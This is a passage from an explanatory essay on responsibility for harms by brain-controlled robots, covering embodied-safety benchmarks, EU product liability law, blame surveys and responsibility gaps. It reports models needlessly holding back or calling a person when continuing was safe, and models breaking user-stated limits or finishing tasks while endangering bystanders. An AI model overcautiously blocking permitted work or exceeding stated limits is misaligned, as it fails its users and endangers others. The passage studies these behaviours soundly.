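Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes would do, as it did with confirmation. Suppose each stop counts as 1 unit of harm, so the 184 stops total 184. They are easily justified if they catch 24 mistakes that would each do 1,000 units of harm, but not if they catch 24 wrong cups of tea at 5 units each, which total only 120. A designer could also have the robot pause and ask after an alarm instead of cancelling the errand.

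Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues tried the idea with a real robot in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017). The robot chose between two objects while a person watched, and the system used the watcher's error-related potentials to correct its choice. With only two options, ruling one out identifies the correct one. In a kitchen, where a robot has many options, the signal would show only that the robot had done something the user didn't like.

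Unlike confirmation, error signals might catch an incomplete goal as well as a misread one. A user who watched her robot head for a queue would probably be alarmed, even though it had read "ham" correctly. Neither experiment tested whether error signals can do this, and they couldn't work for a user who was asleep.

### Do robots respect limits that nobody stated?

Designers can't list every limit either. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense limits that are too numerous to write down, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not pointing a knife at someone. Many designers now use language and vision models to plan a robot's actions, partly in the hope that the models learned this common sense in training.

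Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind created ASIMOV, a test in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a situation that is described or shown to it. The situations are drawn partly from hospital injury reports. The best result was 84.3 percent agreement with human judgements, from a model given a "constitution", a list of written rules that another model had generated from similar examples.

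The second version of the test is harder. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 percent of the time on average. The best models scored 74 percent when they had to judge how an action would affect the danger. They also did worse with video, which is closer to what a robot's cameras provide. Jindal and colleagues then gave the models explicit limits, such as a maximum weight to lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. So even a user who states a limit can't be sure the robot will keep to it.

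Unlike the order "get ham", these tests direct the model's attention to safety. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a robot refuses a dangerous order from tests such as IS-Bench, where the order is neutral and the danger appears as the robot works. A robot could refuse every dangerous order and still act unsafely at the deli counter. It could also pass an ordinary competence test despite acting unsafely. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) points out that a model may complete its task while hitting somebody nearby, and reports that such unsafe successes remain common.

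The most recent of these tests, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to the ham errand. It gave models an instruction with either one image or a sequence showing a robot partway through a task. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with extra safeguards, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also correct a failure itself or call a person. To pass, it had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step.

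The table gives results for the sequences. "Went ahead unsafely" means the model simply continued when it should have refused, asked, added safeguards or called someone. "Held back needlessly" means it did anything other than continue when continuing was safe.

| Model | Passed | Went ahead unsafely | Held back needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 1.8% | 36.8% |
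| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model for robots | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| The same model after safety training | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

The large models seldom ignored a danger altogether, but they often chose the wrong way to deal with it. The ham errand belongs with the tasks that are acceptable if the robot adds safeguards. Multiplying the pass rates that Cui and colleagues give for each step puts GPT-5.5 at about 64 percent on these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 at about 51 percent. Even these figures are generous, because a model could pass by naming half of the safeguards on the researchers' list. Its plan might include driving slowly but leave out staying clear of the queue.

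The last two rows show what can happen when a designer trains for caution. The model stopped going ahead when it was unsafe, but it also held back in most of the cases where it could safely have continued. It called a person in 55.6 percent of the cases it could have fixed on its own, up from 7.1 percent. So many unnecessary calls would soon bore its user, just as having to confirm every cup of tea would.

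The scenes in this test were computer-generated and no robot moved, so the scores measure judgement rather than driving. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model halts a real humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. This would have protected the customers at the deli counter, but the robot might not have been able to get the ham before the shop closed. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers refusing unsafe steps and asking for human help when uncertain.

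Designers can read these results too, so one who lets a language model plan a robot's route through a shop can't plausibly claim afterwards to have trusted the model's common sense. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices should cover. For a grocery robot, another safeguard might be a separate sensor that stops the wheels before they reach a person, whatever the model has planned.

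### Decoders that nobody can explain

Decoders that use machine learning derive their rules from examples, and even experts may be unable to explain a particular result. Wolkenstein and colleagues treat a decoder's output as evidence of the user's state of mind, and they borrow three worries from the ethics of algorithms. The evidence may be inscrutable, because nobody can follow how the program reached it; inconclusive, because the program has found only a correlation; or misguided, because the data were biased.

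Wolkenstein and colleagues cite work suggesting that emotional states are harder to detect in older people's brain activity. If a designer tested a passive BCI only on students, its accuracy figures might be badly wrong for a 75-year-old user.

Even when a decoder is accurate, it can be unclear what the robot should do. In an example from Wolkenstein and colleagues, a BCI detects that a wheelchair user feels uneasy and stops the chair. The user may have been uneasy without wanting to stop, and if a stranger was following him, he may have wanted to go faster. Wolkenstein and colleagues conclude that someone has to decide in advance which mental states should guide the device. This is another decision for the designer, preferably made with the user.

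They suggest that opacity matters less in a BCI than in, say, credit scoring, because a decoder uses a fairly narrow set of data and its user is the one who lives with the results. But they accept that this changes when a brain-controlled wheelchair hits a passer-by. It changes even more with a grocery robot, which works among strangers while its user is elsewhere.

Opacity seems to weaken the case for blaming anyone. The user can't correct a fault she doesn't understand, and the designer may not understand it either. Wolkenstein and colleagues consider several remedies. Designers could give up machine learning, but their BCIs would probably work less well. They could have the system explain each decision afterwards, but users might come to trust a device that is still often wrong. Wolkenstein and colleagues think auditing is more promising. An auditor runs simulations or studies real use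 to test how reliable the system is, without needing to understand how it works inside.

Auditing also makes opacity a poor excuse for the designer. A designer can measure how often a decoder mistakes "stop" for "go", on which days and with which users, even if nobody can explain its mistakes, just as a company can test how often a drug causes bleeding without knowing why. Wolkenstein and colleagues say that designers keep some responsibility for testing their algorithms. If the designer never ran a test that would have revealed the fault, the difficulty of explaining that fault is little excuse.

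Opacity is a better excuse for the user than for the designer, because the user can't run thousands of tests at home. Wolkenstein and colleagues also mention the comparison with pet owners, but a robot, unlike a pet, is designed. Its maker chose how it would work and could have found out more about how it might misbehave.

### What product liability law requires

In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that anybody was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She need not have bought the product, so a customer at the deli counter can claim.

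Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the previous directive, from 1985. The new directive covers software as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or on a distant server. A company that sells a defective decoder as a component of a robot can therefore be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

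A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses and interactions with other products, and the needs of its intended users. A robot for people with paralysed faces might be defective if its emergency stop requires a working jaw.

Foreseeable use includes some mistakes. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the example of a person who loses concentration while operating a machine. Forgetting a limit on an errand for ham very probably counts too. The recitals add that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a designer couldn't escape liability for a defective robot just by warning that it may drive through queues.

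Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software updates under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This matters for BCIs because their designers may adjust the decoder for years.

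A manufacturer can also escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for a fault that ordinary testing would have revealed, even if nobody could have explained the fault.

The directive deals with opaque technology partly through rules about evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the robot's logs. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, and good logs would help it do so.

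Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products put on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so two identical robots sold a month apart could fall under different laws. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

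The directive covers manufacturers and certain other businesses, such as importers, but not a private person who uses a robot at home. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a person's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. A customer who wants to sue the robot's user for carelessness must therefore still rely on national law.

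## Whom do users and onlookers blame?

A customer injured at the deli counter may be able to claim compensation from the robot's manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. She may still blame the person who sent the robot. Two surveys suggest that many people would agree with her, at least when asked in general terms.

### Two surveys

*The Asilomar Survey* (Nijboer, Clausen and colleagues, 2011) asked 145 BCI researchers at a 2010 conference in California, about half of those who attended, how far they agreed that users are responsible for the actions they carry out and the messages they send with a BCI. *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology* (Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) put a similar statement to 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in Germany, in an online survey in the summer of 2018 with a sample chosen to represent the population.

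| Is the user responsible? | BCI researchers | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Agree completely | 7.6% | 33.0% |
| Agree less strongly | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Don't know, or neutral | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| Disagree | 13.2% | 5.8% |

Both groups mostly held the user responsible, but the public was much more certain. The two surveys used different scales, so their results can't be compared exactly. The scales probably don't explain the difference in the first row, though. The German scale offered two milder kinds of agreement and the researchers' scale only one, so fewer people should have chosen "completely" on the German scale.

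The researchers' comments suggest a better explanation. Many of those who answered "I don't know" wrote that the answer would depend on how accurately the BCI decodes the user's intentions, whether the user knows it is unreliable, whether it was working properly at the time, and the user's competence and state of mind. Someone who knows how often decoders fail is likely to think of such conditions, but most of the German respondents had little reason to. Only 31.2 percent said they knew what a BCI was, and 7.6 percent said they had tried one.

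The researchers had a reason to blame users, since they build these devices and might be held responsible for an accident if the user isn't. But most of the conditions they listed would excuse a user, so self-interest doesn't seem to have dominated their answers.

Before answering, the German participants watched a two-minute video in which a researcher explained the technology, a paralysed person moved a robotic arm, and a woman flew a small drone. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the video showed BCIs in a rather positive light, although it also mentioned the training and mental exhaustion involved. The statement about responsibility didn't mention an accident or a decoding error. Someone who has just watched a user move an arm as she intended may readily agree that she is responsible for what it does, but might answer differently after seeing the arm throw water at a colleague.

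In the German survey, 69.1 percent of respondents also agreed that an action through a BCI is still a human action. Since 76.1 percent held the user responsible, at least 7 percent of the sample must have done so without agreeing that the action was human. They may have been unsure whether it was, but their answers are also consistent with comparing the user to a dog owner, who is responsible for what the dog does.

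Neither survey asked about the designer. A person can hold both the user and the designer responsible, so the 76.1 percent figure doesn't show that the public would excuse the designer. In the German survey, 56.3 percent wanted the law to regulate BCIs and 44.6 percent thought people should need a licence to use one, which suggests that many respondents didn't want to rely only on users' judgement.

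To find out what people think about the grocery robot, a researcher would have to describe specific accidents to them. One group could read that the user asked for her phone but the decoder chose the kettle. Another could read that the decoder correctly identified "ham" but the robot drove through the queue. If both groups blamed the user equally, the general answers would be stronger evidence than they are now.

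### Users who disown their mistakes

People who have used a BCI seem less willing to accept responsibility. For *The Power of Thoughts* (2021), Schmid and Jox interviewed 24 healthy users, including gamers, developers and people who had steered a flight simulator with a BCI. According to Schmid and colleagues, users tended to deny their responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions.

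This doesn't mean that most BCI users would deny it. The interviewers chose people with different kinds of experience to hear a wide range of views, and such a sample can't show how common each view is. The interviewees also didn't all agree, and *Die Kraft der Gedanken* (Schmid, 2019), a thesis on the same interviews, divides them into three groups according to how they assigned responsibility.

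Perhaps they were making excuses, since people often take credit for a success and blame a failure on something else. But they may also have learned things from using a BCI that the public didn't know. Of the German respondents, 45.1 percent said they would practise every day for four weeks to learn to use one, whereas most of the interviewees wouldn't practise regularly without a medical need. The interviewees had found the device tiring and the electrode cap uncomfortable, and presumably they also knew what it is like to imagine one movement and get another.

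A user who commands a left turn and gets a right turn can correctly say, "I didn't do that." But it would be unfair for her to also deny responsibility for an earlier decision to take an unreliable machine into a crowd.

Users can also reasonably claim successes more readily than failures, up to a point, because a success matches what they intended and a misread command doesn't. This excuse is unfair if a user applies it to her own mistakes, such as forgetting to mention the soapbox race.

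People who use BCIs for medical reasons may see things differently from gamers. For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine such users, who saw themselves as active operators of the technology and valued it because it let them take part in social life. Someone who communicates through a BCI risks a lot by disowning what it does, because other people may then wonder whether her successes are her own.

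Not everyone wants a device to take the blame for what they do. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Klein and colleagues of 15 people with deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. The participants discussed a future version that would adjust itself to their brain activity. One concern was that other people might hold the device responsible for what its user did or said, which would weaken the user's own sense of accountability. Because these implants act on the brain, the concern may not apply to a robot that only receives commands.

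Relatively little BCI research examines these attitudes. Kögel and colleagues found 73 publications that used social research methods, but most of those involving users were about how usable the device was and how well it worked. Comparatively few examined in depth how users saw themselves.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of having done something oneself the sense of agency. It normally accompanies our movements so reliably that we hardly notice it. But according to *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, Vlek and colleagues found that BCI users can believe they caused something when they didn't.

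In *Visual feedback dominates the sense of agency for brain-machine actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), participants used imagined movements to control what they saw on a screen, and the researchers sometimes altered the display so that it no longer matched what the decoder had read. Participants generally felt less in control when the two didn't match. But when they were controlling the BCI badly and the alteration corrected the result, they could feel strongly in control, sometimes more so as the correction became larger. Their sense of control apparently depended more on seeing the right result than on having produced it.

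This could make a user overconfident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her own commands would steer an arm to the right place 60 percent of the time, and the robot's software corrects enough of her errors to raise this to 90 percent. If she feels responsible for all the successes, she will think her own commands miss one time in ten. If she then switches off the assistance, or uses another robot without it, she will miss four times in ten. The difference can be large. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the paralysed participant couldn't place a single block correctly without the copilot.

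This finding also matters for interpreting the interviews. If users judge their control by the outcome, a bad outcome may make them feel that they weren't in control, even if the device did what they commanded. A user who says "that wasn't me" after an accident might therefore be sincere but mistaken. Evans and colleagues didn't test harmful outcomes, but their finding is a reason not to treat a user's confidence or denial as proof of what she commanded.

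Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) found a closer connection between feeling and control in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*. In two experiments, participants in EEG caps learned to move a robotic hand by imagining movements. They estimated the delay between the hand's key press and a tone that followed. People usually perceive a delay as shorter when their own voluntary action caused the second event, so the estimates indirectly measured participants' sense of agency.

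Participants had a weaker sense of agency when they had less control over the robotic hand, but not feeling the bodily sensations that normally come with moving a hand did not appear to weaken it. Those who controlled the hand better also felt more strongly that it was under their control and that it belonged to their body.

The two teams' findings are compatible. Better control usually produces better results, so a feeling based on results will usually track control too. The feeling stops tracking control when something other than the user improves the results. Evans and colleagues arranged for this to happen, and a robot with shared autonomy does it all the time.

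Delay judgments may also be a poor measure of agency. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Buehner argued that a delay seems shorter because people believe one event caused the other, whether or not anyone acted intentionally. If he is right, participants who thought the delay was short may simply have noticed that the robotic hand's key press caused the tone. Participants' direct reports about control avoid this problem, but people may say what they think the researchers expect.

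Both experiments used healthy volunteers. *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of a man paralysed in all four limbs who had an implant in his motor cortex. The interface turned his attempts to move into electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles, which moved his hand. The researchers varied whether the feedback matched the movement the decoder had read, and asked whether he felt in control.

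Activity in the participant's motor cortex reflected both the mismatches and his sense of agency, and also affected how well the interface worked. So the feeling of control may be more than a by-product of using a BCI. A decoder that ignores this feeling could perform worse, while one that detects it might also be able to detect errors, as systems that recognise error-related potentials do. Because the study had only one participant, it can't show how much this would help other people.

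All of these experiments tested movements that participants saw within moments of commanding them. Under goal control, a user might give a command at half past five and see nothing more until the ham arrives. If she judges her control by results, getting the ham may make her feel that she handled the errand well, even if the robot nearly knocked someone over on the way. Nobody has shown that the results of Evans and colleagues apply to errands like this. If they do, a user who sees only the outcome would have trouble noticing that she should stop sending the robot into crowds.

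### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

Research on cars provides better evidence about how onlookers divide blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a second driver who could intervene shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine.

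When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. When a person and a machine shared control, and the main driver made a mistake that the second failed to correct, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The person's mistake seemed to draw attention away from the machine's.

Rainey's grocery accident resembles the case with two mistakes, because the user didn't think about the other customers and the robot had no default constraint to protect them. If onlookers judged it the way Awad and colleagues' participants judged the cars, they would focus on the user and pay too little attention to the robot. If the robot alone had failed, they would presumably blame the robot.

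*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* seems at first to contradict this. Liu and Du described crashes of partly automated cars to 1,045 people in four experiments. Participants judged a crash more harshly, and thought the victim should receive more compensation, when the automation caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one. They also assigned more blame to the automation and its creators than to the driver.

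But Liu and Du compared accidents that had one cause, whereas in Awad and colleagues' study, the machine received less blame when the person had also made a mistake. People may be particularly angry at a machine that kills someone by itself, but focus on the human's mistake if there is one. A manufacturer would then have a strong incentive to point out anything the user did wrong.

Onlookers may also blame people for outcomes they could hardly have avoided. Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. A driver supervising an automated car may be slow to take over when it suddenly fails. Participants recognised that automation made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

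If onlookers make too little allowance for a driver's reduced control, they may do the same with BCI users, who may have even less chance than a driver of preventing an accident.

The comparison with cars works best for a brain-controlled wheelchair, whose user is present and steers it while software helps avoid obstacles. It works less well for a robot on an errand. Onlookers can't see the user and may not even know there is one, so they might blame the robot or its maker first. A BCI can also misread a command, whereas a car almost always turns the way the driver steers. And people may be more lenient with a user who needs the device because she is paralysed, as Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu think they should be. The car experiments don't show which of these differences would matter most.

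### Should the law follow what people think?

A large majority can blame the wrong person. If three-quarters of onlookers blamed a user for a decoding error she had no reason to expect, their agreement wouldn't make her careless. They might just not know how a decoder works. Similarly, the number of people who blamed the drivers in Beckers and colleagues' study doesn't make that judgement fairer.

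Public opinion still matters to lawmakers, because a rule that most people find outrageous may not last. If the law excused every BCI user because her control was imperfect, the public, which mostly holds users responsible, might demand a ban on brain-controlled robots in shops. Even a shopkeeper who would otherwise never ban a wheelchair might ban one if he thought nobody would be held responsible for the damage it caused.

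This doesn't mean the user has to pay. The surveys suggest that people want users to answer for their actions, but don't show whether they would object if the manufacturer or an insurer compensated the victim. Many might accept this as long as a user who knowingly sent a dangerous robot into a crowd was still criticized.

Based on their results, Awad and colleagues suggest that governments may need to set safety standards by law for cars with shared control. If juries tend to overlook a machine's mistake when a person has also made one, leaving these standards to jury verdicts could put too little pressure on manufacturers. The same argument applies to brain-controlled robots if jurors judge their users the same way, and it is stronger where the designer could have prevented the accident more easily than the user.

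Respondents who have only seen a two-minute video may expect too much or too little of a robot. European product liability law partly avoids this problem because its standard is the safety people are entitled to expect, rather than what they actually expect. A court can correct for mistaken expectations by hearing from engineers who have tested the decoder.

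## How should responsibility be divided between user and designer?

Suppose a grocery robot breaks a man's hip. Its user forgot to mention the other customers, and its designer never made it avoid people. Dividing responsibility could mean dividing the blame, the compensation, or the duty to explain the accident and repair the fault.

Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two removal men each leave the other to secure a piano and it rolls down the stairs, neither can say he deserves only half the blame because there were two of them. The user and the designer can both be fully to blame for the broken hip, or neither might be to blame.

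Shares of the financial loss do have to add up to the whole. If the injury costs the man €50,000, the amount other people pay him in compensation and the amount he bears himself must total €50,000.

The duty to explain and repair can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. A designer who tested the robot carefully and missed a fault that nobody could have found still has this duty, because only the designer can change the robot's software and, in most cases, read its logs. The user has a smaller duty of the same kind. She should say what command she gave and keep the robot at home until the designer has found out what went wrong.

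### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually does, so the manufacturer answers for building it badly and the operator for misusing it. But a machine that learns can change its own rules during use, so eventually neither the manufacturer nor the operator may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of harms, nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

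In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices*, Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) describe a similar "accountability gap" for BCIs and related implants. They argue that if engineers can't predict exactly what an adaptive device will do, the device has at least some autonomy. One of their examples is an implant that detects an oncoming epileptic seizure and stimulates the brain to prevent it. If the implant misses a seizure and somebody gets hurt, blame could fall on the patient, the programmer, the company or the regulator that approved the device. Kellmeyer and colleagues ask whether responsibility might then be spread so widely that nobody can be held to account.

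Implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous, already raise this problem. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite observational studies in which up to 13 percent of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misclassified their heartbeat. Patients don't decide whether the device delivers a shock, so they can't be accountable for the consequences of an unnecessary one. In 2016, Kellmeyer and colleagues thought a faulty BCI posed almost no risk to other people, since it would probably just spill a drink or misspell a word. They expected the risk to increase if people began to control large, mobile robots.

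Unpredictability can be a reason for blame, as it was for the zoo manager who let out the tiger, so it doesn't by itself show that there is a responsibility gap. Kellmeyer and colleagues themselves mention another reply, which is that engineers arguably remain accountable however autonomous a device becomes, because they decide how much decision-making to build into it.

Grübler (2011), in *Beyond the responsibility gap*, denies that BCIs create a responsibility gap. He distinguishes between describing an event from the outside and interpreting it from the first-person perspective. His point seems to be that if we list every cause of a robot's movement, we find neurons, software and motors, but nobody who controls them all. But the user, like the cook with the hot oil, can be responsible without controlling every detail.

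She is not necessarily responsible for everything that happens on the errand. If the robot learned overnight to classify people in white coats as furniture, and neither she nor the designer could fairly have been expected to foresee this, Matthias's responsibility gap remains.

Many supposed responsibility gaps, however, are only gaps in the evidence. Wolkenstein and colleagues describe the problem much as Bublitz and colleagues describe their "epistemic gap", and *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) describes it similarly. Somebody may have been at fault even if we can't tell whether the user or the decoder started a movement, and a better log might show who. Even a complete log wouldn't solve Matthias's problem, because it could show that nobody did anything wrong.

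People can fill part of a gap by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever happens. A firm that sells a learning robot could promise to pay for any injury it causes, or the law could require this. This would compensate the injured man, but it wouldn't make anyone blameworthy. Wolkenstein and colleagues also mention attempts to give machines moral reasoning, so that the machines might be responsible. Moral reasoning might prevent some accidents, but holding the robot responsible wouldn't help the man with the broken hip, since the robot has no money and no reason to care about his anger.

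We could also accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, as we do when a gale blows a roof tile onto a car. This is reasonable if the user and designer were careful and the victim receives compensation. But designers have an interest in calling every accident unforeseeable, so we should reach that conclusion only after somebody has investigated the accident and looked for a test that would have revealed the fault.

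### The user as owner or driver

One proposal is that the user should answer for the robot as people answer for their cars, dogs or children. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* attributes the comparison with cars to Clausen, and the comparisons with dogs and children to Guglielmo Tamburrini. The best argument for the proposal is that the user chose to send a dangerous machine among strangers and benefits from the errand. It also lets the victim hold her to account without first finding out what happened inside the decoder.

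The comparison with a dog doesn't settle how strict the rule should be. Under the German Civil Code, someone who keeps a dog as a pet must pay if it injures a person, however careful the keeper was. But a shepherd whose working dog bites someone can avoid liability by showing that he took proper care. A paralysed person who relies on her robot is more like the shepherd, and a hobbyist is more like the pet owner. So someone who accepts the comparison could still treat Nina more leniently than Rick.

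Søren Holm and Teck Chuan Voo also think responsibility for BCI actions may be less complicated than it looks. Schönau and colleagues cite them for the idea that we can reason about such actions as we do about everyday ones, by checking whether the outcome matches what the user intended. This check works well when a user wants her phone and the robot brings the kettle, but it doesn't settle Rainey's case, which depends on what the user should have foreseen.

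The strongest objection to treating the user like a dog's owner is that the designer keeps far more control over a robot after selling it than a breeder keeps over a dog. A designer can change the behavior of 10,000 robots with one update. It seems unfair to hold the user responsible for a change she didn't choose and may not know about.

A defender can reply that the user can answer to the victim without bearing the final cost. She could pay the man with the broken hip, then recover the money from the designer if the robot was defective. But this would leave the user, who may be paralysed, to take a large company to court. The reply works only if she has an insurer that will pay the victim and pursue the company for her.

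### The robot as a faulty product

*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* also credits Tamburrini with discussing the opposite approach, which treats unintended actions as flaws in the device. The manufacturer then bears the cost, as producers regularly do when their goods cause damage. This approach is attractive because the manufacturer, unlike the user, can spread the cost of a few accidents over thousands of sales and can often prevent the next one.

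"Unintended" is too broad a category because it includes injuries caused by a user's carelessness. A user who sends her robot into a crowd after it has hit three people doesn't intend it to hit a fourth, and one who turns off its collision sensor because the beeping annoys her doesn't intend it to hit anyone. If every unintended injury counted as a flaw in the device, the robot's price would rise to cover the injuries, so careful users would pay for careless ones, and some people who need a robot might no longer be able to afford one.

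Schönau and colleagues read Grübler as holding users ultimately responsible for unintended outcomes because they deliberately take on the risks of using a BCI. But people can deliberately take on only the risks they know about, so this argument does not make users responsible for risks the designer hid from them.

The product proposal can still work if it covers only injuries that the user neither intended nor could fairly be expected to prevent. Alternatively, the manufacturer could pay every victim first and then recover the money from reckless users. This would be more practical than having the user pay first, because a company can usually find the money and already employs lawyers.

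### Responsibility in proportion to control

Kellmeyer and colleagues suggest that the more a person is "in the loop", the more responsible she is for the outcome. They compare two versions of the seizure implant. The first works without telling the patient anything. She has some responsibility for having agreed to the implant, but isn't accountable for any particular seizure. The second shows her a traffic light that turns red when a seizure is likely. If she sees a red light, climbs a ladder anyway and falls, she may be accountable for what happens.

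Schönau and colleagues similarly base responsibility mainly on intentional control. If a malfunction removes the user from the control loop, she gradually loses responsibility too. *The Spectrum of Responsibility Ascription for End Users of Neurotechnologies* (2021) develops this idea by distinguishing how a device makes control possible from how the user exercises it. According to Livanis and colleagues, the resulting range of liability depends on how much control each type of BCI gives the user.

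This proposal explains why someone who steers a brain-controlled wheelchair into a pedestrian usually bears more responsibility than someone whose chair swerves by itself. But it seems to reward people for giving up control. The user of a grocery robot could send it out, take a nap, and then claim that she wasn't in the loop.

In *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, Rainey (2024) imagines a court case that raises a similar difficulty. Smith and Jones crash into each other while wearing devices that stimulate the brain to improve concentration. Smith says he can't be to blame because his device made him an especially careful driver. Jones says he can't be fully to blame because his device was influencing his brain. If the manufacturers, called as witnesses, insist that the devices work, they help Smith but also support Jones's claim that he was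 not in full control.

The reply to Jones also applies to the napping user. Rainey notes that if Jones had so little faith in his ability to stay in control, we might question his wisdom in using the device at all. We can likewise trace the napping user's responsibility back to her decisions to send the robot and take a nap. Once a control proposal counts such earlier choices, giving up control no longer excuses her.

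A designer could also abuse the proposal by giving the user control in name only. Suppose the robot sends her 60 alerts on every trip and gives her half a second to respond to each. The alerts warn her but give her hardly any more control. A traffic light makes a patient more responsible only if she can see it, understand it and get off the ladder in time.

The software's settings don't determine each party's share of responsibility. In policy blending, which combines the user's command with the robot's, α is the robot's weight in the final command. An α of 0.7 doesn't make the designer 70 percent responsible. If the user steers straight at a customer while the robot tries to avoid him, the user is to blame even though the robot has most of the control. If two safe commands combine into a dangerous one, the main mistake is the designer's choice to blend them that way, whatever the value of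 α.

### A joint action that a person directs

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2018) suggests in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that people and machines often act together. An automated car or military robot has limited agency, since it can pursue a goal and adapt to what it finds. But it acts for the people who set its goals and supervise it, so we should look to them for responsibility.

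This account fits a delegated goal well. It explains why we say the user "got ham" although she didn't move, and it gives little support to anyone who blames the robot for making an unexpected choice. Kellmeyer and colleagues think an adaptive device may satisfy their criteria for agency. Even if it does, this account leaves no responsibility gap, because the people who put the device to work still have to answer for doing so.

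The main objection to blaming the person in charge is that the user and the designer both direct the robot, so we still don't know which of them to blame. The user sends it to get ham, while the designer decides what it does when somebody is standing in its way.

Nyholm can reply that we should ask more specific questions, such as who was supervising the machine and who could change how it worked. In the deli case, the user directed the errand and the designer directed how the robot carried it out. That seems right, but the answers depend on what each was able to do and should have done, and we could ask about those things without deciding whether the robot was acting at all.

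### Why counting causes doesn't settle the shares

It would be convenient if we could calculate each party's share from what caused the accident. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way of measuring causal responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). To find how responsible one factor was, we count the smallest number of other changes needed before that factor alone would decide the outcome. If that number is *k*, then

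degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

In their voting example, if a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

Now suppose the robot injures the customer only if the user leaves a limit out of her goal and the designer leaves out the default constraint that would have supplied it. Either of them alone could have prevented the injury, so *k* is 0 for both, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

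The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, gives different numbers. It averages the difference each party makes when the parties are added one at a time, in every possible order. If the user's mistake is added first, the default constraint still protects the customer, so the user's contribution is 0. Adding the designer's mistake then results in the customer getting hurt, so the designer's contribution is 1. The contributions are reversed in the other order, so each party's average is (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or one half.

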